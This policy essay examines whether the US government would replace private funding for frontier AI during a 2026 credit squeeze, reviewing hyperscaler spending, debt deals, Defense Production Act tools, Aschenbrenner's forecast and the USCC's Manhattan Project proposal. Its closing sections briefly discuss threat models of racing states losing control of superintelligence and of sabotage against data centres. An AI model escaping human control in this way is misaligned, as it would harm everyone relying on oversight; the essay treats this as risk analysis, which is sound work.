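# State funding as a substitute for private AI capital, and the national-security case for it

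## What a financing gap in AI would be and how a state could fill it

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. This work is expensive, mostly because it needs very large data centres full of specialised chips, and nearly all of the funding for it in the United States has been private. Governments have played smaller roles as customers, funders of academic research and issuers of permits. Since 2024, some officials, executives and researchers have argued for a larger government role, usually because they believe that advanced AI will shape military and economic strength and that the United States must not fall behind China. Whether governments would fund the work if private investors stopped is a narrower and much less settled question.

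A financing gap is the difference between what AI developers plan to spend and what private investors, lenders and company revenues will cover. A state substitutes for private capital when it funds work that private sources have stopped funding. A grant to a laboratory that investors were willing to fund anyway is not substitution.

### Who pays now

Money for frontier AI comes from developers' customers, share sales, borrowing, and the cash the largest cloud companies make in their older businesses.

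OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, had revenues of about $13 billion and $4 billion in 2025, according to *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University. By May 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had passed $47 billion, according to *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). But Epoch AI estimates that the infrastructure the largest laboratories want would cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their profits.

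Share sales cover part of the difference. Some of the biggest investors in OpenAI and Anthropic are chipmakers and cloud companies, which get money back when the two companies order chips or computing time from them. Ramzanali calls this circular financing and warns that a small problem at one company can spread quickly to the rest.

The heaviest spenders are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data centre companies: Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. In March Ramzanali put their 2026 capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and the chips in them) at about $700 billion. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that Wall Street's consensus forecast for the year's AI spending had risen from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026), an analyst's tally of company statements, by the end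 of October the four companies other than Oracle expected to spend a combined $720 billion to $740 billion, including more than $210 billion spent between July and September.

Much of this money has little to do with frontier models. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Alphabet and Meta also build frontier models, so the share for all frontier developers is higher. Still, a state that wanted only to keep frontier development going would need to spend less than the headline figure.

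Until recently, the hyperscalers could fund all their spending from the cash their businesses produced. Epoch AI fitted growth trends to their filings from 2023 to early 2026 and found capital expenditure growing at about 70 percent a year, against 23 percent for operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment. On those trends, capital expenditure would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, though starting the fit at a different point moves the date anywhere from the second quarter to the fourth. The projection only extends past trends and does not forecast what AI will earn. The date also varies widely by company. Oracle's capital expenditure had already exceeded its operating cash flow, while Microsoft's would not do so until about 2028.

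Events have roughly followed the schedule. Advisor Perspectives (2026), an investment commentary, dated the crossing slightly earlier, to the second quarter. In the third quarter, by Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash than they took in. Over the full twelve months, the four companies in that count still had $62 billion left after capital expenditure, down from $209 billion a year earlier. All five hyperscalers remain profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its years of use, but they now need outside capital to keep increasing their spending.

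Large technology companies have been raising outside capital. Alphabet sold $85 billion of shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Six companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, Nvidia and SpaceX) sold about $244 billion of bonds in roughly the first half of 2026, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025 and $17 billion in 2024. These Wall Street Journal figures appear in 赵's *AI债务泡沫要破了？* ("Is the AI debt bubble about to burst?"), which also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the hyperscalers could borrow about $510 billion more if they carried as much debt as the big American banks do. Goldman expects them to spend $5.8 trillion on AI between 2025 and 2030.

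A laboratory with no long record of profits has to borrow less directly, as Anthropic did in a deal described in Epoch AI's case study. Anthropic signed a five-year lease on more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. A company set up only for this deal arranged to borrow $34.5 billion, in stages, to buy the chips and lease them out. Anthropic's payments go to the lenders, who can claim the chips if the payments stop. Broadcom, a supplier that profits from the deployment, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders on the largest protected portion accepted 5.75 percent interest, while those who lent the last $4.5 billion, without Broadcom's promise and last in line for repayment, wanted 8.5 percent. Google similarly backed the rents on five data centres, which carry another $15.2 billion of debt. Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the near-term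 limit on frontier AI.

### The autumn of 2026

Evidence from the following months weakened that conclusion. Worldwide AI debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to the newsletter *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026). *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026) described Wall Street reaching its limit. According to a Chinese market report, 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026), yields on AI infrastructure debt rose into double digits, and the price of insurance against default jumped for Oracle, SpaceX and Broadcom. Broadcom matters most here because its credit made Anthropic's chip deal cheap. The same report adds that Citadel Securities, the trading firm behind much of the alarm, was not forecasting a credit crunch, and that technology giants raised tens of billions of dollars that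 same week.

Share prices fell too. The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology companies, reached a record on 6 October. On 29 October Alphabet lost almost 13 percent, or $500 billion, of its market value after results that *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) called a mixed bag for the sector. In the midterm elections that followed, voters backed limits on data centres, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Nasdaq then entered a correction, a drop of 10 percent from its peak, a week after Alphabet's fall. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the larger companies in the Nasdaq 100 were on course to lose more than $2 trillion that day. They fell by more than 4 percent again on 25 November, according to *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (The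 Irish Times, 2026), and on 4 December the Composite dropped 2.4 percent to 24,187.

A falling share price means that each new share raises less money, and it makes lenders nervous, though it takes no cash out of the company. The companies most exposed are the neoclouds, smaller firms such as CoreWeave and Nebius that rent out computing power and rely heavily on debt. Both had lost at least half their market value since the October record, and insurance against a CoreWeave default cost more than ever. The hyperscalers had barely changed their spending plans. Microsoft cut its 2026 plans by $5 billion, but it did so because outside suppliers were late with capacity, and Fitzgerald thought the hyperscalers would probably spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027. Those plans predate the worst of November, which makes them weaker evidence. On these figures, a financing gap had opened for the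 neoclouds by early December but had not reached the hyperscalers.

### Two kinds of gap

Private funding for AI could stop because investors lose confidence or because credit tightens. In the first case, sales disappoint, new models impress few customers, and investors conclude that AI will not earn back its cost. In the second, interest rates rise, banks reach their limits on lending to one industry, and insurers and pension funds have bought all the data centre debt they want, so companies cannot borrow even though their models are improving and their order books are full.

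The national-security case for public money assumes that whoever has the best AI will hold a large military or economic advantage. That assumption still holds in a credit squeeze, so an official can tell Congress that the asset is sound, that lenders temporarily cannot lend more, and that a rival with a state-run banking system will not wait. The assumption is weaker if investors have left because models stopped getting better or because customers found little use for them, since a rival who pulls ahead would then gain less as well. The official would also be asking taxpayers to buy something that investors, who had every incentive to judge it correctly, had just refused.

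A technology can matter a great deal to a state and still be a poor investment. Nuclear submarines, for example, are important for defense, but no private investor would build one for the returns. Competition might push the price of AI down to its running cost, so that developers never recover what they spent even though the models keep improving. The security argument for state funding therefore remains fairly strong if investors doubt that AI will be profitable, but is weak if they doubt what AI can do.

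The evidence from the autumn of 2026 fits a credit squeeze better than a general loss of belief in AI, though there was also real doubt about profits. Reuters traced the neoclouds' troubles to higher interest rates since late summer, and the American government was paying about 5 percent to borrow for ten years. Parekh's reading was that money had become scarce while the technology still worked, and Microsoft's finance chief told analysts "We still have demand that exceeds supply." But OpenAI's revenue had been flat for two months and was nearly 20 percent below its internal target, after what Xinhua called a muted response to its latest model. The two causes are hard to separate in practice, because a lender who asks for 10 percent usually lacks both money and confidence.

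Ramzanali distinguishes instead between a bust confined to the AI industry and a crash across the whole economy. In a confined bust, hyperscalers halt construction and cut research, and neoclouds fail. In a wider crash, the losses reach insurers, pension funds and banks, and the government comes under pressure to save the financial system. In 2008 that meant trillions of dollars in loans, guarantees and purchases of securities. Such rescue money goes to lenders, so AI laboratories may receive little of it. Ramzanali opposes a bailout of AI firms in either case, and wants Congress to turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud and fund publicly useful AI research that companies drop. That research funding would count as substitution for private capital, though its purpose would hardly be to win a race.

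### What a state can do

In the United States, Congress controls federal money, but the president and the agencies can do a good deal under existing laws. However, several of the instruments available to them don't provide cash, which is what a developer in a financing gap needs.

| Instrument | Who must approve it | Does the company get cash? |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation for grants or research | Congress, then the agency that spends the money | Yes, to keep |
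| Purchase of AI services or computing | The buying agency, within funds that Congress has voted | Yes, in return for delivery |
| Loan | The lending agency, under a law that creates and funds the programme | Yes, to repay with interest |
| Loan guarantee | The same as for a loan | Yes, but from a private lender |
| Bought shares | An agency with legal power to hold shares and funds to buy them | Yes, if the company issues new shares |
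| Tax relief | Congress | Usually no; it keeps more of its own |
| Looser rules | Federal agencies, Congress, or state and local governments, depending on the rule | No |
| Priority order under the Defense Production Act | The president, or a department acting for the president | Only the normal price of the order |

An appropriation is a law by which Congress lets an agency spend a stated sum. It is the most direct instrument but also the slowest, because Congress usually votes money a year at a time, while credit can disappear in weeks. Government purchases bring a company revenue, and they can also help it borrow, because it can borrow against a long contract, much as lenders advanced money against Anthropic's lease. But agencies generally cannot promise money that Congress has not yet voted, which limits how long and how firm such a contract can be.

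Loans and guarantees stretch public money further. Budget law makes an agency set aside the loss it expects over the life of a loan, not the whole amount it lends. If it expects to lose five cents on the dollar, $1 billion from Congress supports $20 billion of lending. A loan guarantee is the government's promise to repay a lender if the borrower cannot. It works like Broadcom's promise, with the Treasury in Broadcom's place. The gap between 5.75 and 8.5 percent suggests that such a promise saves at most about $660 million a year in interest on the $24 billion of debt that pays 5.75 percent. This is an upper limit because those lenders are also repaid before the others, which helps lower their rate. Guarantees are cheap in a credit squeeze, when the borrower will probably pay and the expected loss is small. After a loss of belief, the expected loss is large, and the agency needs nearly as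 much from Congress as a grant would cost. A backstop is any standing promise of public support that takes effect if private financing fails, and the word has become a political liability for companies that use it.

The Federal Reserve can also lend in an emergency if the Treasury secretary consents, without a new appropriation. Since 2010 the law has required its emergency lending programmes to be open to a broad group of borrowers, so it could not lawfully design one to save a single laboratory.

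A government can take an equity stake, which is part ownership of a company through its shares, so that the public gains if the company recovers. This helps the company's finances only if it brings in new money. If the government buys shares from existing shareholders, the money goes to them rather than to the company, and if it takes shares in exchange for a grant it had already promised, it adds no money. Tax relief in the form of a deduction is worth a lot to Microsoft but very little to a laboratory with no taxable profit, unless Congress makes the benefit payable in cash.

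Looser rules might matter more than their place in the table implies. Fear that local opposition would stop construction caused part of November's fall, and analysts at the bank UBS thought about 30 percent of the American data centre capacity expected in 2028 could be at risk. Faster permits could bring private money back without the Treasury spending anything. But states and towns, where the opposition is, hold much of the authority over land and electricity.

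The Defense Production Act of 1950 contains several powers that people often confuse. Title I lets the president order a company to accept a contract for national defence and fill it ahead of all others. The act defines national defence broadly enough to include energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure. The supplier may not charge more than it would for a comparable ordinary order, and the act protects it from claims by customers whose orders are delayed as a result. A priority order could move a laboratory up the queue for chips or turbines if the government judged its project necessary for defence, but an order for another buyer could equally move it down. In both cases, the laboratory would still need money to pay for the equipment.

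The third title allows loans, guarantees, purchase commitments and grants to expand production of something essential to defence, if the president finds that private industry cannot reasonably be expected to supply it in time without help. Congress has to authorise any help above $50 million for a single shortage. The president can waive both the finding and this limit in a declared national emergency, but Congress still has to put money in the fund that pays for the help. Another title lets the government demand information from companies and lets competitors cooperate with some protection from antitrust law. Most of the act lapses unless Congress renews it every few years.

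### Telling substitution from ordinary support

Announcements about AI and national security tend to blur promises, private investment and public money. Four questions separate them.

1. Who pays? A president can announce a project that private companies finance entirely.
2. What does the money buy? A chip factory, a power line, a laboratory's training run and a scientific computer for government researchers all pass for AI spending, and only the training run is frontier development itself.
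3. What sets the payment off? Some money flows on a fixed schedule. Other money depends on a default, an official finding or a fresh vote.
4. Does it replace private money or come on top of it?

The fourth is the hardest to establish because it depends on what investors would have done otherwise. Anthropic's lenders put up $4.5 billion without any promise from Broadcom. If the government had guaranteed the other $30 billion, the guarantee would have been partly a subsidy to a deal already under way, since some of that money would surely have come without it, at a higher interest rate. Substitution is clear only when private backers have abandoned a project, or visibly could not finance it, and a public payment keeps it going.

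If a state replaced lost private funding, a market bust could no longer be relied on to slow AI development. In Ramzanali's account of an industry bust, construction halts and research budgets shrink, which could be expected to slow the race to build stronger AI. But a government that paid because of a race with China would have its own reasons to keep going, and it would not need the models to make a profit. It could also attach conditions on security or safety testing that private investors never ask for, so public money would not necessarily speed up development.

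## The calls for a Manhattan Project for AGI

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, entirely at government expense. Two calls for a similar programme drew wide attention in 2024. Its goal would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system at least as good as people at nearly all mental tasks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who soon afterwards founded an AI investment fund, predicted such a project in *Situational Awareness*, his essay series published in June. In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, recommended one. Both based their case on security. Private money for AI was plentiful at the time, and neither suggested that it was about to run out.

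### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In the chapter *The Project*, Aschenbrenner lays out a rough timeline. In 2025 or 2026, AI models beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving and bring large technology companies more than $100 billion a year. Then come the first frightening demonstrations, such as a model that helps novices make biological weapons or one that breaks into critical computer systems on its own. Perhaps the government also discovers Chinese spies inside the leading laboratories. Scientists, executives and officials gradually agree that AGI is close and that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, will soon follow. Around 2026 or 2027, people in the Pentagon and Congress start asking whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. The laboratories "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), and Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for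 chips and power. By 2027 or 2028, a few hundred researchers have moved to a secure site and a trillion-dollar computing cluster is under construction.

He allows that the government might nationalise the laboratories, but he expects a looser joint venture between cloud companies, laboratories and the government, perhaps through defence contracts like those the Pentagon has with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. In a footnote he concedes that this would leave far more in private hands than any earlier project to build a weapon of mass destruction. Private companies make parts for American nuclear weapons, for example, but may never possess a finished one.

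He thinks a slow government can suddenly spend a great deal because of two precedents, the atomic bomb and Covid. Albert Einstein's letter to the president in 1939 led to a committee, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 (about $135,000 today) to support his research, and the full effort began only in December 1941. In late February 2020, hardly any American official took Covid seriously, but within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP.

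Covid spending is the more useful precedent for a financing gap, because much of it replaced income that businesses and households had lost. But in Aschenbrenner's sequence, alarming progress in AI prompts the government to spend. If investors left because models had stopped improving, there would be less cause for alarm, and his forecast gives no reason to think that Congress would replace their money. His forecast fits a credit squeeze better, though he does not discuss one, because the models would keep getting more powerful while the laboratories ran short of cash.

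### Why he expected the government to step in

Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as a prediction, though he also plainly thinks the project is the best of several bad options. His first reason, which he thinks would be enough by itself, is security. *The Project* argues that no private company could protect its models against the full effort of Chinese intelligence. A spy who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would have the whole system. Protecting them would require vetting and constantly monitoring staff, securing workplaces and physically defending data centres, and only a government can do some of this.

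His second reason is the chain of command. If superintelligence is the most powerful military weapon, a chief executive who controls it might be able to overthrow the government. Courts, elections and military norms have restrained the people who control nuclear weapons, and he trusts those institutions more than the special governance arrangements of AI companies. He also thinks a merged project would be safer, because competing laboratories have a commercial reason to rush, while a merged project with a lead over China could use part of that lead to delay a training run by, say, three months if its safety tests looked ambiguous. Finally, he wants the United States to lead a coalition of democracies and stop other states from building their own superintelligence.

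All of this applies equally to a laboratory with plenty of money and one that is running out. One would expect a financing argument in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, the chapter on the cost of the buildout. Aschenbrenner estimates there that the largest training cluster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2028 and more than $1 trillion by about 2030, when it would use the equivalent of over 20 percent of current American electricity production. He thinks AGI itself will probably need no more than about $100 billion.

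He expects revenue to justify this spending. If a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million paying subscribers bought a $100-a-month AI add-on, for instance, Microsoft would take in about $140 billion a year. He writes that willingness to spend does not seem to be the binding constraint, and that electricity, land, permits and construction are scarce. To ease these shortages, he recommends deregulation and natural gas, neither of which requires an appropriation.

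He mentions public money only twice, in passing. He says the 2030 cluster might "take a national consortium". Later, after arguing that automating office work would repay the investment, he adds that "if nothing else" national security could motivate a government project. The second remark comes close to suggesting that state funding could replace private capital, but he offers it as a fallback and doesn't explain how or when private investors might fail.

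In the same chapter, Aschenbrenner notes that the Manhattan and Apollo programmes each peaked at about 0.4 percent of GDP, or, by his conversion, roughly $100 billion a year today (Epoch AI later estimated how large a training run a project on that scale could support). The four hyperscalers in Fitzgerald's count expected to spend more than seven times as much in 2026. Although some of that spending has nothing to do with frontier models, a project as large as the Manhattan Project would still add only modestly to private spending. The trillions that Aschenbrenner expects are closer to wartime finance. He notes that the United States borrowed more than 60 percent of its GDP in the Second World War, equivalent to over $17 trillion today.

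A government project could also drive private money away. Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic partly on the profits they might make from selling their best models. If the government merged the companies and decided who could use those models, investors would have good reason to stop contributing, and public money would have to replace theirs. Aschenbrenner expects companies to return to civilian products once the dangerous period has passed, much as Boeing used what it had learned from military bombers to build the 707 airliner, but he does not explain what investors would own in the meantime.

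### The forecast against events

| What Aschenbrenner predicted | His date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide AI investment of about $500 billion a year | 2026 | Four hyperscalers alone expected capital expenditure of $720 billion to $740 billion |
| A single company with AI revenue of $100 billion a year | Mid-2026 | OpenAI at about $50 billion in November; Anthropic past $47 billion in May |
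| Companies worth $10 trillion | 2025 or 2026 | Alphabet worth roughly $4 trillion before its fall in October |
| Fear in Washington and talk of a Manhattan Project for AGI | 2026 or 2027 | Talk since November 2024; the government's part in taking two leading models offline in June 2026 |
| Laboratories merged, trillions appropriated, the project under way | Late 2026 to 2028 | No merger and no such appropriation |

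He forecast investment well. His numbers looked extravagant to many readers in 2024, but the real ones came out higher, though the figures in the first row are not strictly comparable because some of the hyperscalers' capital expenditure goes on things other than AI. His prediction of more than $1 trillion a year by 2027 also looks reasonable. He was, if anything, cautious about capability, since by late 2026 models were solving research problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. He was too optimistic about revenue for any single company, although OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about what he expected one technology giant to earn.

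Washington has followed Aschenbrenner's predictions less closely. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how two of the most capable American models went offline worldwide for 18 days in June because of the US government. This is fair evidence that the alarm Aschenbrenner predicted arrived when he expected it. But the alarm led the government to restrict AI, which cost the Treasury almost nothing and cost the companies sales. He assumed that officials who understood what AI could do would want to build it themselves, but they can also respond by slowing down the companies that are building it.

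His window for the project runs to 2028, so he could still be right. He also expected the government to be late. Still, there would normally be signs of a joint venture of that size well in advance, such as draft legislation, budget requests or talks between the companies, and there were few by December 2026.

### The commission's recommendation

The USCC advises Congress on the security implications of trade and economic relations with China. It can hold hearings and publish recommendations, but it cannot fund a programme. All 12 members approved its *2024 Report to Congress*, and the first of the report's 32 recommendations was that Congress create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI before anyone else. The commission defined AGI more demandingly than most people do, as systems that match or exceed human abilities in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest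 human minds at every task".

It asked Congress for two things. The first was broad authority for the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, along with funding for those contracts. Agencies usually can't promise money that Congress has not yet approved, but this authority lets them commit to several years of purchases at once, often with a cancellation payment if Congress later doesn't provide the money. Companies can borrow against long contracts, so these could help in a credit squeeze even before the government had paid for much.

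But the commission named no sum. Tong reported for Reuters, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, that the proposal stressed partnerships between government and industry but gave no specific investment strategies. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, suggested to Reuters that faster permits for data centres could be one example. Faster permits would be useful, but they are far smaller in scale than the Manhattan Project. Since the proposal could mean either permits or hundreds of billions of dollars, it is little evidence of what Congress would be willing to pay.

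The second request was for the secretary of defence to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating. DX is the higher of two ratings in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the rules for priority orders under the Defense Production Act. Suppliers must fill DX orders first, then DO orders, then ordinary commercial ones. A company that receives a rated order must place rated orders with its own suppliers, so the priority passes down the supply chain. The Pentagon reserves DX for programmes of the highest urgency. Those that have had the rating include the Trident nuclear missile and the mine-resistant trucks that the army needed quickly in Iraq in 2007.

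A DX rating could get a laboratory its transformers or chips months earlier, but the laboratory would still have to pay for them. The rules allow a supplier to refuse a rated order if the buyer cannot meet the supplier's usual payment terms, so a laboratory that had run out of money could lose its priority. The rating also helps less when many buyers hold it. If every order in the "ecosystem" carried a DX rating, suppliers would generally have to fill the one with the earliest delivery date first, and AI companies would gain no advantage over each other, only over everyone else, including other defence programmes. The system also does not bind foreign manufacturers, and TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips in Taiwan.

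The recommendation combined a form of contract that could attract private lenders, an unspecified amount of public money, and a priority rating that helps only companies that already have funds. The commission wanted Congress to start the programme straight away to win a race. It did not propose payments that would begin if private investment fell.

### What came of it

The commission kept pressing the idea after the change of administration. In February 2025, Axios interviewed the vice chair, Randall Schriver, and another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, about it for *US-China commission pushes race to AGI*. Axios saw that both parties broadly wanted to outcompete China, at a time when neither Congress nor the administration wanted to regulate AI much.

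Congress does not appear to have created or funded a Manhattan Project for AGI by December 2026. The closest it came was probably a provision in the defence policy law for fiscal year 2026 that required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI. A committee can lead to spending, as the uranium committee of 1939 eventually did, but it does not itself buy computing power. In November 2025 the White House compared its Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI for scientific research, to the Manhattan Project.

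The commission itself then stopped calling for an AGI project, at least in public. USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* makes 28 recommendations and marks ten as the most important. Nine of the ten are published in USCC's *Recommendations*, and none of those calls for such a project. The tenth is classified, and the public knows only that it concerns competition with China in advanced technology. It could be a revised version of the AGI proposal or something else.

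The language of an all-out race had meanwhile shifted from AI to quantum computing. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* includes a national goal, "Quantum First", for the United States to achieve an advantage in quantum computing by 2030. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* described this as an effort to stay ahead in both quantum technology and AI, but the actions the commission listed all concern quantum research, training and laboratories. The commission asked for "significant funding" and again gave no figure.

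On AI itself, the commission's main concern in 2025 was access to chips. It wanted to keep the most advanced legally exportable chips out of China's physical possession and let customers there use them only through the cloud, renting from providers that verify their customers' identities and report suspicious activity.

The same list includes a proposal to fill a financing gap, but in biotechnology. The commission wrote that the industry outside pharmaceuticals "faces a financing shortage that threatens U.S. competitiveness", and asked Congress to let the Energy Department lend to biotechnology companies and guarantee their loans. It also wanted federal agencies to sign binding multiyear contracts for their products. The commission evidently accepted the argument that a state should pay when private investors do not, for reasons of national strength, but in late 2025 saw no need to apply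 it to AI, where investors were paying more than enough. It also recommended a government finance body that could buy equity stakes and guarantee purchases, to support advanced manufacturing, supply chains and critical infrastructure. Congress could presumably write the body's rules to cover data centres, but the commission did not ask for that.

The USCC published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* on 18 November 2026, during the sell-off in technology shares. By then Schriver and Kuiken, who had promoted the AGI project to Axios, were the commission's chair and vice chair. The report has a chapter on China's attempt to control the whole AI industry "from Wafer to Weights". According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* ("US Congress's annual China report released"), the commission made 30 recommendations. It called for independent security assessments and time-limited permits before anyone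 uses Chinese open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, in critical infrastructure, national security work or systems that hold sensitive personal data. It also asked Congress to make exporters of advanced AI chips certify that their sales to China would not take up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs. Radio Free Asia's summary doesn't mention an AGI project, but that is only weak evidence that the commission had dropped the idea, because the summary had 30 recommendations to cover.

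The certification rule resembles the DX rating of two years earlier. Both would give American buyers priority for scarce components, which makes sense if American developers have money but lack chips. Even in November 2026, when lenders were pulling back, the AI measures in that summary dealt with supply and security rather than finance.

Congress has also become more worried about cheap Chinese models than about who reaches AGI first. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in September on legislation to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In November a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second House committee found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used by American companies because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best.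 It found no American open model that competes at the same price and performance, and its first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative".

Public support for such a model would be AI funding with a national-security motive, but it would mostly pay for something private investors never funded, because a model anyone can download for free is hard to make money from. It would do little for a laboratory that could no longer afford its next frontier training run. The committee chairmen compared the situation with Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecoms companies. Congress was warned about their equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and years later taxpayers had to spend billions of dollars to remove it.

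### Was China racing?

The commission wrote as if China were already in a race to AGI. On the day it published, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in The Obsolete Newsletter that the commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". The objection is serious because an American project intended to beat China to AGI might itself start the race.

Later testimony has supported Lovely. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI (Chan, 2026). He said their approach covers everything from chips to applications and treats AI as a powerful tool. *Two Loops* (USCC, 2026), a March working paper by the commission's own researchers, gives a similar account. It describes how China uses open models across its factories, which generates industrial data that can improve later systems.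 It warns that restricting China's access to training chips may not prevent this, because running an open model takes much less computing power than training one. If this account is right, China could gain a large economic advantage without trying to reach AGI first, and an American crash programme to build AGI would be the wrong response.

However, DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, openly say that they want to build AGI. The House Homeland Security Committee investigation found that state policy and capital support China's open models, though it also attributed much of their apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. In November 2026, a bulletin listed at USCC's *Research* noted that China had proposed rules to restrict exports of its frontier AI models, which suggests that the government considers them strategic. This evidence does not show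 that China has its own Manhattan Project, but it makes it harder than it was in 2024 to argue that China is interested only in factory software.

This objection is weaker against Aschenbrenner's argument than against the commission's. He expected China to start a serious AGI effort once it noticed how powerful the technology was becoming, and his worry about espionage applies even if China's only plan is to steal American work.

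Weak evidence also might not stop a government from paying. The original Manhattan Project began largely out of fear of a German bomb. By late 1944, American investigators in Europe had established that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the project continued. In its 2025 quantum recommendation, the USCC "presumes" that China is racing and is probably hiding its best work. By that reasoning, a lack of evidence can count as a sign of secrecy. Lovely's objection is therefore stronger as an argument against funding a project than as a reason to predict that nobody will fund one.

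### Whether AGI resembles the bomb

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, doubted that the atomic bomb was a good model for AI. The physicists of 1942 were trying to build one kind of device, and everyone would know whether it had worked. AGI has no agreed endpoint, and nobody has a test for whether a system surpasses the sharpest minds at every task, so the people running a programme to "acquire" it could declare success early or keep asking for money indefinitely. Companies also sell the same AI model to banks, hospitals and armies, whereas a bomb has one use and one buyer.

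The last difference matters most for funding. No private investor was paying for an atomic bomb in 1942, so the government had to pay for everything or go without. AI developers have had customers and shareholders from the start. A state that wants powerful AI can usually wait for private companies to build it and then buy access, which is much cheaper than paying for development. The case for state funding grows stronger only if those companies falter.

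Aschenbrenner replies in *The Project* that nuclear technology had civilian uses too, and that governments nonetheless treated it as a weapon first. His version of the project, with its contractors and joint venture, looks more like the procurement of a bomber than like Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. This makes the analogy more plausible as a description of government control, but an AGI project would still lack a clear end point.

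### Sabotage and self-defeat

Other critics accept that superintelligence could decide who dominates the world, and conclude from this that a national project would be dangerous. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, made this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If the United States openly started a project to gain overwhelming military power, they argue, China could not safely let it finish. China would have every incentive to interfere beforehand, first with spying and cyberattacks on training runs and then, if those failed, with attacks on power plants or data centres. Huge data centres are hard to hide and defend. The United States would have the same incentive to interfere with a Chinese project, so each side can hold the other back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction,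 by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang favour government support for making AI chips in the United States and measures to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists. Public money for a chip factory makes the country less dependent on Taiwan without signalling a bid for dominance.

Their deterrent depends on how well each side can see the other's progress. A rival has to know that a project is close to success before it can decide to sabotage it, and satellites can spot a new power station much more easily than a breakthrough in algorithms. An attack on American data centres could also start a war, so a Chinese leader might hold back even with good intelligence. A privately funded cluster should also frighten China about as much as a public one of the same size, if the models are equally capable. Aschenbrenner expected sabotage too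 but drew the opposite lesson, that data centres would need government protection.

*The Manhattan Trap*, published by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman soon after the commission's recommendation, argues that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also show why it would be self-defeating, since even the winner could lose the security or democracy it raced to protect. A state races because it believes superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage. If so, its rival has a reason to attack before losing, which raises the risk of war between great powers. The racers also have less time for safety work, so they are more likely to lose control of what they build. If a government does succeed, whoever commands the system may no longer need to answer to voters or courts.

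Katzke and Futerman think that the dangers of superintelligence make the race between the two states a trust dilemma, rather than the prisoner's dilemma that people often see in an arms race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did, and a reassuring promise changes nothing. But if racing alone is likely to end in war or loss of control, each side does best when both hold back, and it races only because it fears that the other will race. Reliable ways to check what the other side is doing can then be enough to make restraint the rational choice for both.

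The argument depends heavily on how dangerous each government thinks superintelligence is. A leader who considers loss of control unlikely will still see a benefit in winning alone, and so still faces a prisoner's dilemma. The argument also requires effective inspections, which may be feasible for large data centres but much less so for research. Aschenbrenner shares some of these fears but expects a strong American lead to provide time to deal with them. He proposes negotiating from that lead, offering other countries a share of the benefits if they give up their own projects. Katzke and Futerman think that trying to gain such a lead could itself cause the disaster.

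This disagreement would affect policy if private funding failed. On Aschenbrenner's view, a government that let frontier work lapse would throw away the lead on which everything else depends. A government that agreed with Katzke and Futerman might see the shortfall as a chance to negotiate limits with China, provided China's developers were slowing down too.

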